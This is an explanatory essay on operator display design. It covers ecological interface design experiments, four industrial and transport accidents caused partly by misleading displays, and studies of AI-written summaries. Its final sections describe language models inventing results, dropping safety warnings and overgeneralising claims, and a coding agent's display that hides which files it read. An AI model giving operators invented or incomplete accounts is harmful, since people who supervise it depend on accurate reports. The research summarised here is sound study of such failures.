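Alphabet compression is the amount of information that a process discards, which is a benefit because it leaves less for the next person to handle. Potential distortion measures how wrong someone would be if they reconstructed the original from the output and what they already know. Cost is the energy, time or money spent on both. On this account, the London Underground map is good because it inaccurately draws lines of different lengths and shapes as the same straight line, omitting detail that travellers don't need to count stops.

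The formula explains why leaving things out can help, but it is harder to use for calculations. Its inventors published it without the experiment reviewers had asked for, and instead added a section on how someone might prove it wrong. Reconstruction is also a demanding standard for an operator, who can decide whether to stop a pump without redrawing yesterday's flow chart from memory. Distortion matters to her when it changes what she does.

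One experiment found a psychological downside to a fuller screen. In *Memory recall in a process control system*, Vicente (1992) had 24 graduate students watch a simulated plant called DURESS, in which two pumps, two heaters and six valves supply warm water to two reservoirs. One display had 16 readings, and the other had those 16 plus 18 more. The students watched for 25 to 30 seconds, then the screen went blank and they estimated the final value of every reading.

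The students remembered the 16 shared readings less accurately when they had watched the fuller display. Vicente attributes this to their having to spread their attention over 34 values. The difference may shrink with practice, because students who started with the fuller display later did better on the simple one than students who had started with the simple one, perhaps because they had learned to pick readings out of a crowded screen. Remembering values is also only part of an operator's job, and an operator in a control room can look at the display again.

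### Ecological interface design

Vicente chose the 18 additional readings in the DURESS experiment according to ecological interface design. He and the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen introduced this approach around 1990 to help operators deal with events that a system's designers had not foreseen.

Vicente and Rasmussen, in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, start from the fact that nobody can see the important properties of a complex plant with the naked eye. A chemical plant operator can't see energy building up in a tank the way a person crossing a road can see cars coming. If a display only lists temperatures and valve settings, she still has to work out how they fit together. An ecological display also draws these relationships, showing how the parts of the process constrain one another, from the physical components up to laws such as the conservation of mass.

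At the pumping station, all the water from the four pumps should reach the outgoing pipe. Suppose the pumps deliver a total of 200 litres a second and the pipe carries 180. Each reading is within its limits, so an ordinary dashboard shows nothing unusual. An ecological display might draw the four pump flows end to end as one long bar, with the pipe's flow as a second bar underneath. The operator sees at once that the lower bar is too short. Either 20 litres a second are leaking out or a flow sensor is wrong. The display leaves the operator to find the cause and choose an action, so it is still an aid.

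The DURESS display used a similar device for each reservoir. A bar at the top showed the water flowing in, a bar at the bottom showed the water flowing out, and a line joined their ends. The line was vertical when the two flows were equal. When more water flowed out than in, the line leaned, and it leaned further the faster the level fell. A second drawing did the same for energy, and a third linked volume and energy to temperature.

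### The DURESS results

After each clip, the students also had to work out whether the plant was running normally or had a leaking reservoir, a blocked valve or water coming in at the wrong temperature. In half the clips, the readings came from different runs mixed together and obeyed no physical law. Twelve of the students were studying mechanical or nuclear engineering, and the other twelve had never majored in science or engineering.

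Vicente found that participants as a whole diagnosed the plant much better with the fuller display. Most of the improvement came from the engineers. Eleven of the twelve did better at identifying the exact kind of event with the fuller display, and none did worse. Among the other students, seven did better and four did worse, which could easily be chance. The statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the two groups really differed. A cautious reading is that a drawing of a physical law helps people who know the law.

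The fuller display made the students worse at remembering individual readings but better at understanding the plant. The readings they remembered worse were also less useful. Students who diagnosed well tended to remember the flows and energy balances accurately, while memory for valve and pump settings had no significant connection with diagnosis.

The fuller display may also have contained more facts, so the drawings may not account for all of the improvement. In normal running, anybody with the equations could calculate the 18 additional values from the other 16, but the equations no longer hold in a fault. When a valve blocks, its setting stays where it was and the flow through it drops to zero. The simple display showed only the setting, much as a dashboard shows a commanded state. The experiment did not separate the effect of the extra flow readings from the effect of the way Vicente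 drew them.

Even in normal running, an operator can't work out the valve settings from the flows, because different settings can produce the same flows. In the simulation's equations, setting the main valve to 6 and the two branch valves to 3 and 6 gives branch flows of 2 and 4. Setting the branch valves to 4 and 8 instead gives the same flows. If the operator then opens the main valve to 10, the branch flows become 3 and 6 in the first case and about 3.3 and 6.7 in the second. A display of flows alone is therefore enough to show what is happening now, but not to predict what her next action will do.

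The students in the 1992 study only watched, but in a later study, *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, people ran a successor system called DURESS II over six months, including startup, shutdown and faults. One group used an ecological display and the other a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. The ecological group detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them sooner. Individuals differed a great deal, however, so a buyer shouldn't expect every operator to benefit equally.

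### Tests in realistic plants

A real plant has thousands of components, far more than DURESS, which has two pumps. Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, gave professional operators an industrial simulator with one of three displays: the screens then in use, an ecological display based only on an analysis of the plant, or an ecological display that also included information about the operators' tasks.

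Both new displays let operators finish faster and with fewer control actions than the existing screens did. Jamieson reports better diagnosis and higher performance scores only for the display that included task information. Showing the physics of the plant was useful, but it didn't fully replace studying operators' tasks.

The most realistic test produced mostly null results. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) tested six licensed crews from a nuclear power plant in a full simulator of the same plant. The study compared computer versions of the old wall panels, an improved version with small trend graphs, and ecological displays. The new displays covered only the turbine side, so the results come from one operator per crew.

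Each crew worked through six scenarios, only three of which were covered by plant procedures. In every scenario, the crew watched for five to ten minutes before the first alarm, then dealt with the disturbance for half an hour or more. An expert awarded points for actions that specialists had listed in advance.

Overall, the type of display made no significant difference to the scores. The ecological displays had a clear advantage only when operators were watching for problems that no procedure covered. They gave no noticeable advantage when a procedure existed, or after the alarm had sounded and the operators had to bring the plant under control. The theory had predicted an advantage after the alarm too, at least for problems without a procedure.

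Lau and colleagues find the single positive result encouraging because unforeseen events often precede major accidents, and ordinary design methods plan only for foreseen ones. Their argument is fair, and the result fits the purpose of the approach. But the result comes from six turbine operators, and the advantage appeared in one of four combinations of scenario and phase. Lau and colleagues also adjusted the scores statistically for workload, so the figures represent performance at equal workload rather than what a supervisor would have observed.

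Small groups are hard to avoid in this work because few people hold the licences. Anokhin and Ivkin's *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity of Nuclear Plant* also used six licensed operators, in a four-month trial of an ecological display on the Leningrad plant's simulator.

*Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014), written by researchers who use the approach, acknowledges that their work and that of others led to several usability concerns and to misconceptions about what the approach is for. The approach also takes more effort than an ordinary dashboard. Somebody has to analyse the physics of the plant before drawing anything, and the nuclear crews had seven hours of training before their first scenario. The analysis might take an afternoon for four pumps, but an office that handles benefit applications may have no conservation law to base a display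 on.

### Overview first, then detail

Most dashboards reduce clutter by showing a few important items on the first screen and putting the rest behind a click. This practice is well established in control rooms. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for the operators of a particle accelerator, has separate guidance on arranging displays in a hierarchy.

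At the pumping station, the first screen might have one tile per pump, and clicking a tile would open that pump's eight readings. The operator can take in four tiles at a glance and still reach every reading. But if a pump's tile shows an average that looks normal, she has no reason to click through to the reading that shows a hot bearing. Detail can therefore be safely left behind a click only if something on the first screen changes whenever that detail would change what she does.

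Ecological displays instead keep several levels in view at once. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) recommends the same for programming assistants, which could show a rough outline of a program alongside the finished code. At the station, the operator would see the total flow and the four pump flows in the same drawing, and could notice that the total is steady only because pump 2 is compensating for pump 3. If the overview and detail were on separate screens, she would have to remember one while looking at the other.

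Which works better probably depends on the kind of fault. If the builder knows in advance what can go wrong, a tile that changes colour when it happens is quick to read and easy to teach. A fault that nobody foresaw has no tile, and is more likely to appear as an unexpected relationship between readings. Most of the experiments above compared ecological displays with diagrams of pipes and valves, so they don't settle this question. The two methods also combine well. For example, a first screen can show the flow balance and the highest bearing temperature, and link to a second screen that shows everything else.

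### Deciding item by item

In *Task Information Processing Requirements*, a NASA paper on displaying information from an intelligent temperature-control system, Czerwinski first asks what the user needs to know, what she has to do with the data, and which functions belong to the machine. Together with the rule for harmless omissions, these questions give a builder a procedure to follow with one or two operators present.

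1. List the operator's decisions, with the actions open to her in each. "Monitor pump 3" is too vague. "Keep running it, run it backwards, stop it or send a fitter" is specific enough.
2. For each reading, look for two situations that would appear identical without it and need different actions. Include rare faults and a relief operator who doesn't know the station.
3. If such a pair exists, keep the reading, or a shorter form that still separates the pair. A maximum will often do where an average won't.
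4. If no pair exists, mark the reading for removal. When the list is finished, repeat the search with all the marked readings gone at once, because several weak clues can matter together.
5. For anything moved behind a click, name the item on the first screen that would make the operator click. If there isn't one, add it or move the reading back.
6. For everything that remains, decide how the screen will show that the value is old, missing, estimated or merely commanded.
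7. Look for quantities that should balance, such as flow in and flow out, and show them together. This is the only step that helps with faults missing from everybody's list.

For the pumping station and its larger neighbour, part of the result might look like this:

| Reading | Situations that look the same without it | Same action? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bearing temperature | One bearing at 110 °C, or all ten at 65 °C | No | Show ten small bars |
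| Highest one-minute load | A jam, or a steady 120 kilowatts | No | Show it beside the mean |
| Vibration of pump 3 | A rag, or a worn bearing | No | Show it beside the amber light |
| Time of the last flow reading | A steady pump, or a dead sensor | No | Grey out old values |
| Valve position | A closed valve, or a stuck one | No | Show the command and the position separately |
| Second decimal of the mains voltage | 230.14 volts, or 230.11 volts | Yes | Round it |
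| Raw sensor signal in milliamps | The same temperature, in other units | Yes | Keep it off the screen |

The operator doesn't need the raw signal, but a fitter calibrating the sensor does. Removing a reading from the screen is therefore no reason to delete it from the source data. That data costs little to store and may be the only way to find out later what the display left out.

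## Accidents in which the display hid the state of the system

In each of the four accidents below, operators lost track of what their equipment was doing, and official investigators later worked out what the instruments had shown. Three of the displays only gave the operators information. The fourth, on a warship, also transmitted the crew's commands. That made it more than a machine-on-the-loop aid, but the same screens had to show the crew which station was steering.

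### Three Mile Island: a light that reported the command

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to release it, as intended, but then failed to close. Coolant escaped through the valve for more than two hours.

At Three Mile Island, a light in the control room suggested that a valve had shut when it was stuck open. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the light responded only to the electrical signal telling the valve to close. The operators trusted the light and didn't heed other signs of a leak. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, according to the report. So someone had recognized that operators needed to know whether the valve was shut, but the light they were given would be wrong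 whenever the valve stuck open again.

This is the clearest case of a display showing a commanded state as if it had been measured. BTW Media lists other evidence of the true state: a drain pipe hotter than normal, rising radiation in the containment building, water filling the building's sump and falling coolant pressure. But the operators had to piece this evidence together while more than 100 alarms went off. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, several instruments had gone off their scales, and the printer that recorded alarms was more than an hour behind.

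The operators also made a mistake that a better light wouldn't have corrected. They had learned to keep the water in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, at a set level. The water level rose even though the reactor was losing coolant, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that leaving the supply alone would have prevented the damage to the core, even with the valve stuck open.

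AIP's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* quotes the Kemeny Commission's verdict that the main problems were with people, not equipment. The commission accepted that the operators could have kept the accident minor, but denied that "operator error" explained its fundamental causes. It also criticised their training and procedures, and the organisations that had failed to pass on warnings. In 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also interfered with the emergency water. They closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was at only 9% power, so the incident had no serious consequences. Nobody told other plants how their operators should respond to such a failure.

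The commission's recommendations included instruments that show the actual position of valves, alongside much larger changes to training and regulation.

### Kegworth: a correct reading that nobody used

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing towards Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The aircraft shook, and the pilots smelt burning. The captain thought the smoke was coming from the cabin and, based on his understanding of the air conditioning, suspected the right engine. He asked the first officer which engine was causing the trouble, and the first officer began to name the left one, then changed to the right. Nineteen seconds after the shaking began, the captain told him to throttle back the right engine, which was running normally.

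The shaking stopped almost at once, so the pilots believed they had found the fault, and they shut down the right engine. The damaged left engine kept running at reduced power but failed after they increased power for the landing. The aircraft crashed beside a motorway near the village of Kegworth, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

The official *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) describes two new electronic panels of engine instruments, which had replaced an array of separate electromechanical dials. The main panel showed fan speed, exhaust temperature, core speed and fuel flow with large scales and digits, and had red warning lights for all but fuel flow. Vibration appeared on a smaller second panel, where a pointer made of 31 bars of light moved round a scale that had no digits or warning light.

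The left engine's vibration pointer went to the top of its scale and stayed high for several minutes. Tests after the crash found no fault in the instruments, so the information was on the screen, but the pilots did not use it in their decision. *BMI Findings* (2022), in which the American aviation regulator, the FAA, reproduces some of the British conclusions, reports that the new instruments were less conspicuous than the old dials, especially for vibration, and that no separate alert drew attention to the vibration reading.

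The scale also stopped at 5 units, although the broken blade would have produced several times that much vibration. The display therefore didn't show how extreme the vibration was, just as a red light doesn't show how far a temperature is above its limit. Timing may have misled the pilots too. When investigators replayed the recorded flight data on a simulator's instruments, the left fan-speed gauge fluctuated for about 20 seconds but settled for six seconds in the middle. A pilot who looked only during those six seconds might have seen little difference between the engines.

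Three flight attendants and many passengers saw signs of fire from the left engine. Some passengers were puzzled when the captain announced a problem with the right one, but none of them told the crew. The attendants who had seen the fire said later that they hadn't heard him name an engine.

Trimble lists five factors that contributed to the pilots' mistake, and the design of the display isn't one of them. The closest factor is that the pilots didn't take in the instrument readings before throttling back. They also acted too soon and against their training. Only the detailed findings mention that the instruments were less conspicuous and that the pilots lacked simulator training in recognising an engine failure on them. Several of the 31 recommendations address these problems. According to the FAA's *BMI recommendations*, the investigators wanted pilots to learn how vibration readings can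 identify a failing engine, and wanted regulators to adopt a standard way to assess how well new displays convey information to a crew.

### Texas City: a falling level in an overfull tower

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a tall tower that separates lighter from heavier hydrocarbons. They pumped liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed into a drum with a vent stack, and the liquid shot out of the stack (US Chemical Safety Board [CSB], 2025). The resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

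Around midday, the liquid was 30 metres deep, about fifteen times its normal level, according to IChemE. The level transmitter indicated that it was 2.64 metres deep and falling.

The transmitter could measure the liquid level only at the bottom of the tower, by sensing the liquid's buoyant force on a submerged body. Once the liquid covered that body completely, adding more did not increase the force. But the liquid was getting hotter and less dense, which reduced the force, so the reading fell as the tower filled. This was more misleading than a constant reading, which might have made an operator suspicious. The builder of the display had treated readings outside the sensor's range as valid.

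The flow readings could have exposed the error, but one screen showed the flow into the tower and another showed the flow out. An operator who saw them together could have noticed that liquid was only going in, even without knowing the level. The flow-balance drawing in an ecological display would have shown how the two flows compared.

After a vessel overfilled and caused an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, investigators recommended that displays at British refineries show how much liquid was entering and leaving. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) similarly recommended that BP clearly display the balance of material for its distillation towers, and that it install multiple level indicators and automatic controls to prevent overfilling.

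The screens were a small part of the overall findings. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* blames BP as a whole. BP's investigators gave more weight to the role of its workers, and EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reports that they called the failure to follow procedures a critical factor. The preliminary recommendations in BP's interim *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* covered skills, procedures, the location of trailers and the design of the relief system, but not the screens. Looking beyond the screens makes sense, because a flare to burn off the escaping material would have made the accident less severe whatever the operator had seen.

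### USS John S. McCain: a wheel that stopped working

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the busy Singapore Strait. The helmsman was struggling to handle both the steering and the throttles, so the captain ordered control of the throttles moved to the neighbouring station, the lee helm. As the crew made the change on touchscreens, someone unintentionally moved control of the steering there as well.

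A ship's helmsman turned his wheel, got no response and reported a loss of steering. Steering was available the whole time, according to *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. A broken rudder and a transfer of control apparently looked the same to the helmsman, although the first needs emergency steering and the second only needs someone to take control back.

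The transfer also unlinked the throttles for the ship's two propellers. The sailor at the lee helm had orders to slow down, but he reduced only the left throttle, so the right propeller turned the ship further left, towards the tanker. He apparently didn't know what each propeller was doing. Task & Purpose quotes the NTSB's view that the touchscreen deprived him of tactile feedback.

TSIB's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the report by Singapore's transport accident investigators, cites onboard data indicating that steering control was at the lee helm about 20 seconds before 5:21 a.m. The correct information was therefore on the ship at about the time the helmsman reported a steering failure, but nobody on the bridge checked whether it had happened. Control then moved several times between the bridge and an emergency station at the stern. The tanker struck the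 destroyer less than three minutes later, and ten sailors died.

An emergency button would have restored steering on the bridge. According to Paradies (2019), training had led the helmsman and other sailors to believe that the button would send control to the stern.

The investigators disagreed about the importance of the design. In USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), the US Navy blames mainly complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures, and adds poor knowledge of the console. TSIB also emphasises training. The NTSB names the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause, but one of its 27 findings, which the boating magazine PassageMaker reprints, is that the touchscreen design made the operators' errors more likely. One of the NTSB's seven recommendations is that the Navy apply an established design standard when it modernises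 such systems. The Navy later decided to return to mechanical throttles, which suggests that it came to see the design as a larger problem than its first report implied.

### Separating the display from the other causes

The four cases had many other causes besides the displays:

| Accident | Training | Maintenance | Staffing | Management and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | No specific training on the danger of coolant reaching its boiling point | The relief valve stuck, as it had a year before | Supervisors took charge but were slow to recognise the damage | The utility took no corrective action after an operator complained about the control room in 1978 |
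| Kegworth | No simulator practice with failures on the new instruments | Apparently unrelated to the broken blade | Radio calls and checklists kept both pilots busy | Certification had not revealed the blade vibration |
| Texas City | BP's report called for better skills among workers and supervisors | None of the tower's level instruments worked properly | One operator was alone at the controls and had other units to watch | Only three of eight serious incidents with the vent system led to investigations |
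| John S. McCain | Several sailors came from a ship with different controls | No malfunction in the steering | Tired sailors, and a specialist team not due until 6 a.m. | The Navy did not effectively oversee training, procedures or rest |

We can roughly estimate how much the display contributed to an accident by imagining that only the display had been different. At Three Mile Island, a light that showed the valve's true position would probably have led the operators to close the backup valve much sooner. At Texas City, the operator had more than three hours to notice that liquid was going in and none was coming out. The case for a better display is stronger in these accidents because people had time to use one.

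The argument is weaker for Kegworth, where the captain acted after 19 seconds and already had a theory about the smoke. A flashing vibration indicator might have changed his mind, or he might have ignored it. On the McCain, the helmsman would have learned from a large message that the lee helm had the steering, but somebody still had to know how to take control back, and the crew had less than three minutes.

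Nobody can rerun the accident to test these guesses. A better display may have prevented an accident that better training would also have prevented, so dividing the blame into percentages makes little sense.

### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators start from a disaster, so their reports can't show how often the same display helped. Suppose 1,000 pumping stations replace their dials with a new screen. With the dials, 20 stations flooded each year. The screen prevents 15 of those floods but causes three new ones, leaving eight a year. Investigators criticise the screen in three of the eight accident reports. The 15 prevented floods have no reports, so someone who reads only the accident reports may conclude that the screen is dangerous, although the number of floods has fallen by more than half.

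The four investigations don't provide the missing figures. The light at Three Mile Island was presumably right whenever the valve moved as signalled, but nobody counted how often that happened. Trimble's report describes two later incidents in which fan blades broke on other Boeing 737-400s. Those flights could show that pilots were able to identify the damaged engine with the same type of instruments, but these pilots had probably heard about Kegworth and may have paid more attention to the vibration reading.

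The four accidents are also a selected sample, chosen because a display was involved. They show that certain designs can mislead trained people, but they don't show how common such accidents are or which design is the most dangerous.

Hindsight makes the missing information look more obvious than it was. Anyone who knows that the valve at Three Mile Island was open can pick out the hot pipe and the rising radiation as signs of it. The operators didn't know, and had to pick out those signs from more than 100 alarms. A reader who knows that the left engine failed at Kegworth will look straight at the left vibration indicator. The first officer later couldn't remember what he had seen on the instruments that made him choose the right-hand engine, so investigators couldn't establish whether he had looked at that indicator.

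Records fill only some of these gaps. The Kegworth flight recorder stored vibration once every 64 seconds, too rarely to show when the pointer reached the top of the gauge. At Three Mile Island, much of the useful data came from a recorder that the reactor's supplier had installed for the plant's start-up and never removed. According to Soule, it remains unclear who transferred the steering on the McCain. Journalists had to estimate some of the values when they rebuilt the ship's screens for ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*.

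To reduce hindsight bias, TSIB ran a substitution test, which put another person in the tanker captain's position in a simulator to see whether he would react differently. He also slowed down instead of turning, but he ordered full astern, while the captain had ordered half ahead. This suggests that slowing down was a natural reaction, though one volunteer can't show how most captains would behave. TSIB did not report a similar test of the destroyer's touchscreens. To learn how often operators notice a missing or misleading reading, a buyer needs controlled tests with injected faults, in which some operators use a different display.

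### Questions for inspecting a display

These accidents suggest questions for an inspector to ask about a display. The inspector should ask to see each answer demonstrated, because the person who built the display may wrongly believe that a light shows a valve's position.

1. What makes each status light change? Trace it back to a sensor or a command. If "pump stopped" comes on because someone pressed the stop button, disconnect the button's signal from the pump and see whether the light still comes on.

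2. What does the screen show when the true value is outside the sensor's range? At Texas City, it showed a believable number. At Kegworth, the vibration scale stopped at 5, and a faulty signal above 5.25 would have sent the pointer to zero and then made it disappear. The screen should mark such readings as out of range.

3. Can the operator check an important reading against one that would fail for a different reason? Two level sensors with the same wrong setting may agree perfectly. The flow into and out of a tank gives a separate check, and so may a person standing next to it.

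4. Which readings make sense only together, and are they on the same screen? Examples are inflow and outflow, the speeds of two propellers, and the water level and pressure in a reactor.

5. How will the operator notice when a reading she rarely uses reaches its maximum? Try this while she is dealing with other alarms and a phone call. A warning light that works on a quiet afternoon could be lost among 100 others.

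6. Does the screen show who or what has control now? Move control to another station without telling the operator, in a simulator or with the pumps safely isolated. She should be able to find out where it went and how to get it back. If two controls normally move together, unlink those as well and see whether she notices.

7. Have the operators practised a fault on this version of the display? The Kegworth pilots and several of the McCain's sailors had experience with other equipment. Years of experience on the old screen don't answer this question.

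8. What went wrong before, and what did the owner change? Read the operators' complaints and the reports of near misses, including those from other sites. Then recreate the old fault and check that the new display shows it. The light at Three Mile Island would have failed this check.

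## Using AI-written summaries as a display

An inspector can't trace a language model's sentence back to what produced it the way she can trace a status light to the sensor or command that switches it on. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next.

A language model follows no fixed rule about what to leave out of a summary. It may include a warning on Monday and omit a similar one on Tuesday, so nobody can list beforehand which situations will look the same on the screen. When a display instead uses a fixed rule, such as showing the average of ten temperatures, its builder knows what information the operator loses.

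A model can also produce different text from the same records. Many models have a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. The wording of the request matters too. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B, a model Meta released in 2024, on 1,664 questions about patients, each asked in two wordings. The model got about 95% right with the first wording, but in 38 cases one wording produced a right answer and the other a wrong one, which a doctor who asked only once would not have noticed.

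An invented sentence in an AI-written summary adds no information about the equipment, but the operator can't tell that by reading it, because it has the same grammar and tone as the true sentences around it. A failed instrument is sometimes easier to spot, because the needle drops to zero or the line goes flat.

### Four errors in a ten-line log

Suppose the crew at the pumping station wrote these ten lines last week:

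1. Mon 08:10. Fitted new flow sensor to pump 3.
2. Mon 09:00. Ran pump 3 for 20 minutes. Saw no leaks.
3. Tue 14:05. Pump 3 drawing 44 amps, normally 38.
4. Tue 14:30. Ran pump 3 backwards for a minute. Back to 38 amps.
5. Wed 02:10. Pump 3 drawing 44 amps again.
6. Wed 10:00. Replaced six yard lamps.
7. Thu 09:20. Took coupling guard off pump 4. Do not start pump 4.
8. Thu 11:45. Took oil sample from pump 3 bearing. Result due Monday.
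9. Fri 08:30. Repainted gate.
10. Fri 15:00. Pumps 1 and 2 running normally.

A model might summarise them like this:

> The crew replaced six yard lamps and repainted the gate. Pumps 1 and 2 are running normally. Running a pump backwards reduces high current. An oil sample from pump 3 showed no bearing wear. Pump 3 drew high current again on Wednesday.

The summary's worst error is leaving out the instruction not to start pump 4. An operator who reads about the trouble with pump 3 may switch to pump 4, whose coupling has no guard.

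The crew tried running a pump backwards once, on one pump, and the high current came back within 12 hours. The summary overgeneralises this into a rule for all pumps.

The oil result is an invention. The crew took a sample, but the laboratory hasn't reported yet.

The first sentence shows misplaced emphasis. It is accurate, but it mentions the lamps and the gate before a recurring fault, and a busy operator may stop reading before she gets to pump 3.

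These errors need different checks. She can catch the invented result by looking for it in the log, and the false rule by comparing it with the entries for Tuesday and Wednesday. To find the missing warning, she would have to read the whole log, because the summary has no sentence about it to check. To notice the misplaced emphasis, she also has to know which entries matter tonight. Some gaps are harmless, such as the omission of Monday's 20-minute test run, since nothing she does depends on it.

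### Claims that grow in the summary

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured overgeneralisation in 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were based on 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical, and 600 were based on full medical articles.

They checked whether summaries turned a result about particular people into a claim about a whole group, changed a past-tense result to the present tense, or turned a description into advice. For example, one abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for this group.

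Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The newer models produced these numbers of summaries with one:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

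Asking for accuracy made most models' summaries worse and, across the study, nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this with people who think of a pink elephant because someone told them not to, but they acknowledge that this explanation is untested. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

People summarized the articles better than the models did. *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had published expert summaries of 100 of the articles, and these were not significantly broader than the originals. The models' odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times the experts'. But the experts were writing for other experts, and a press office might have done worse.

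Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. Under the same settings, the number of broad summaries rose from 51 with LLaMA 2 to 89 with LLaMA 3.3. The other comparisons are less reliable because Peters and Chin-Yee used programming interfaces for some models and public apps for others. They recommend Claude or older models, since Claude's summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals. But the raw difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still 40 against 20, and the advice is dated. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the release notes for a coding tool that runs on Claude, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as new in November 2026, so a buyer would need to test the model she plans to install.

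The study may also overstate the harm. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as a broader claim, and they did not check whether the broader claims were justified. Many of these changes in wording would make no difference at a pumping station.

The change from description to advice matters more for a machine-on-the-loop aid, because it turns information into a recommendation. It was also rare: each of the four older models did it in three to six of 200 summaries when given a plain request. A station that prints one summary per shift might see unplanned advice every few weeks if its model behaved like these.

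### Wrong sources and changing facts

In another large study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported a test by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and some problem, even if minor, in 81%. The most common significant problem was poor sourcing (31%), such as citing a page that didn't support the claim. Inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%) came next. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%.

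One answer from Gemini combined these errors. It presented a satirical segment from Radio France as news, misquoted it, and linked to a British newspaper's video instead. Links and quotation marks therefore don't prove that a summary is accurate.

The answers had more problems when a story was changing quickly. 47% of the answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An operator's log during a storm is more like the earthquake story, because new numbers keep replacing old ones.

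Among the assistants' answers that the BBC rated, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in the EBU study. This doesn't contradict the finding that newer models overgeneralise more, because the EBU study covered many other kinds of error. The EBU study is also less direct evidence about summaries, because the assistants had to find their own material and some errors came from the search. A model that summarises a maintenance log is given the right document. The raters worked for broadcasters that want more control over how AI companies use their news, which may have made them strict.

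### Omissions in hospital summaries

Hospital records are closer to an operator's log, and the best recent measurement of omissions comes from them. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians examined 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two automated checkers helped them by each proposing the ten most likely omissions in every summary. One was OmitEHR, the tool the paper introduces, and the other was based on the language model GPT-5-mini. The clinicians didn't know which checker had proposed each omission.

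| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini checker |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed omissions | 250 | 250 |
| At least one clinician agreed | 141 | 83 |
| Both clinicians agreed | 71 | 17 |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

At least 24 of the 25 summaries omitted something both clinicians considered clinically meaningful. The number of omissions could be higher, because the clinicians reviewed only what the checkers proposed.

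The two clinicians agreed on only half of the 141 omissions from OmitEHR that at least one of them accepted, so a study with one reviewer could report a very different rate. The sample is also small, and this review compared checkers rather than the models that write summaries, so it can't show whether newer models leave out less.

Estimates of how often models invent content depend even more on how invention is defined. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which models invented content at rates of 15% to 35% when writing clinical notes. It objects that such studies typically count reasonable medical inferences as inventions if nobody said them aloud. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on automatically checking clinical notes, lists *Beyond Literal Summarization* as the work of a documentation vendor, which would benefit from a narrower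 definition of invention.

An AI-written summary of a maintenance log might add that pump 3 "probably has a recurring blockage", which no line in the log states but an experienced fitter might well conclude. In a decision aid, it is safest to count this as an error unless the display labels it as an inference, because the operator is supposed to make the diagnosis and needs to know which part of it the machine has already done.

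### Displays for people who supervise AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by itself. A coding agent, for instance, searches a program's files, edits some of them and runs commands. The person watching it is a human on the loop, but the screen showing the agent's actions can still help her decide whether to interrupt.

In early 2026, Anthropic changed the default display of its coding agent, Claude Code. Users now saw lines such as "Read 3 files" instead of the name of each file the agent read. Anthropic's notes for the 27 January release describe new verb tenses for these collapsed lines but don't include the removal of file names.

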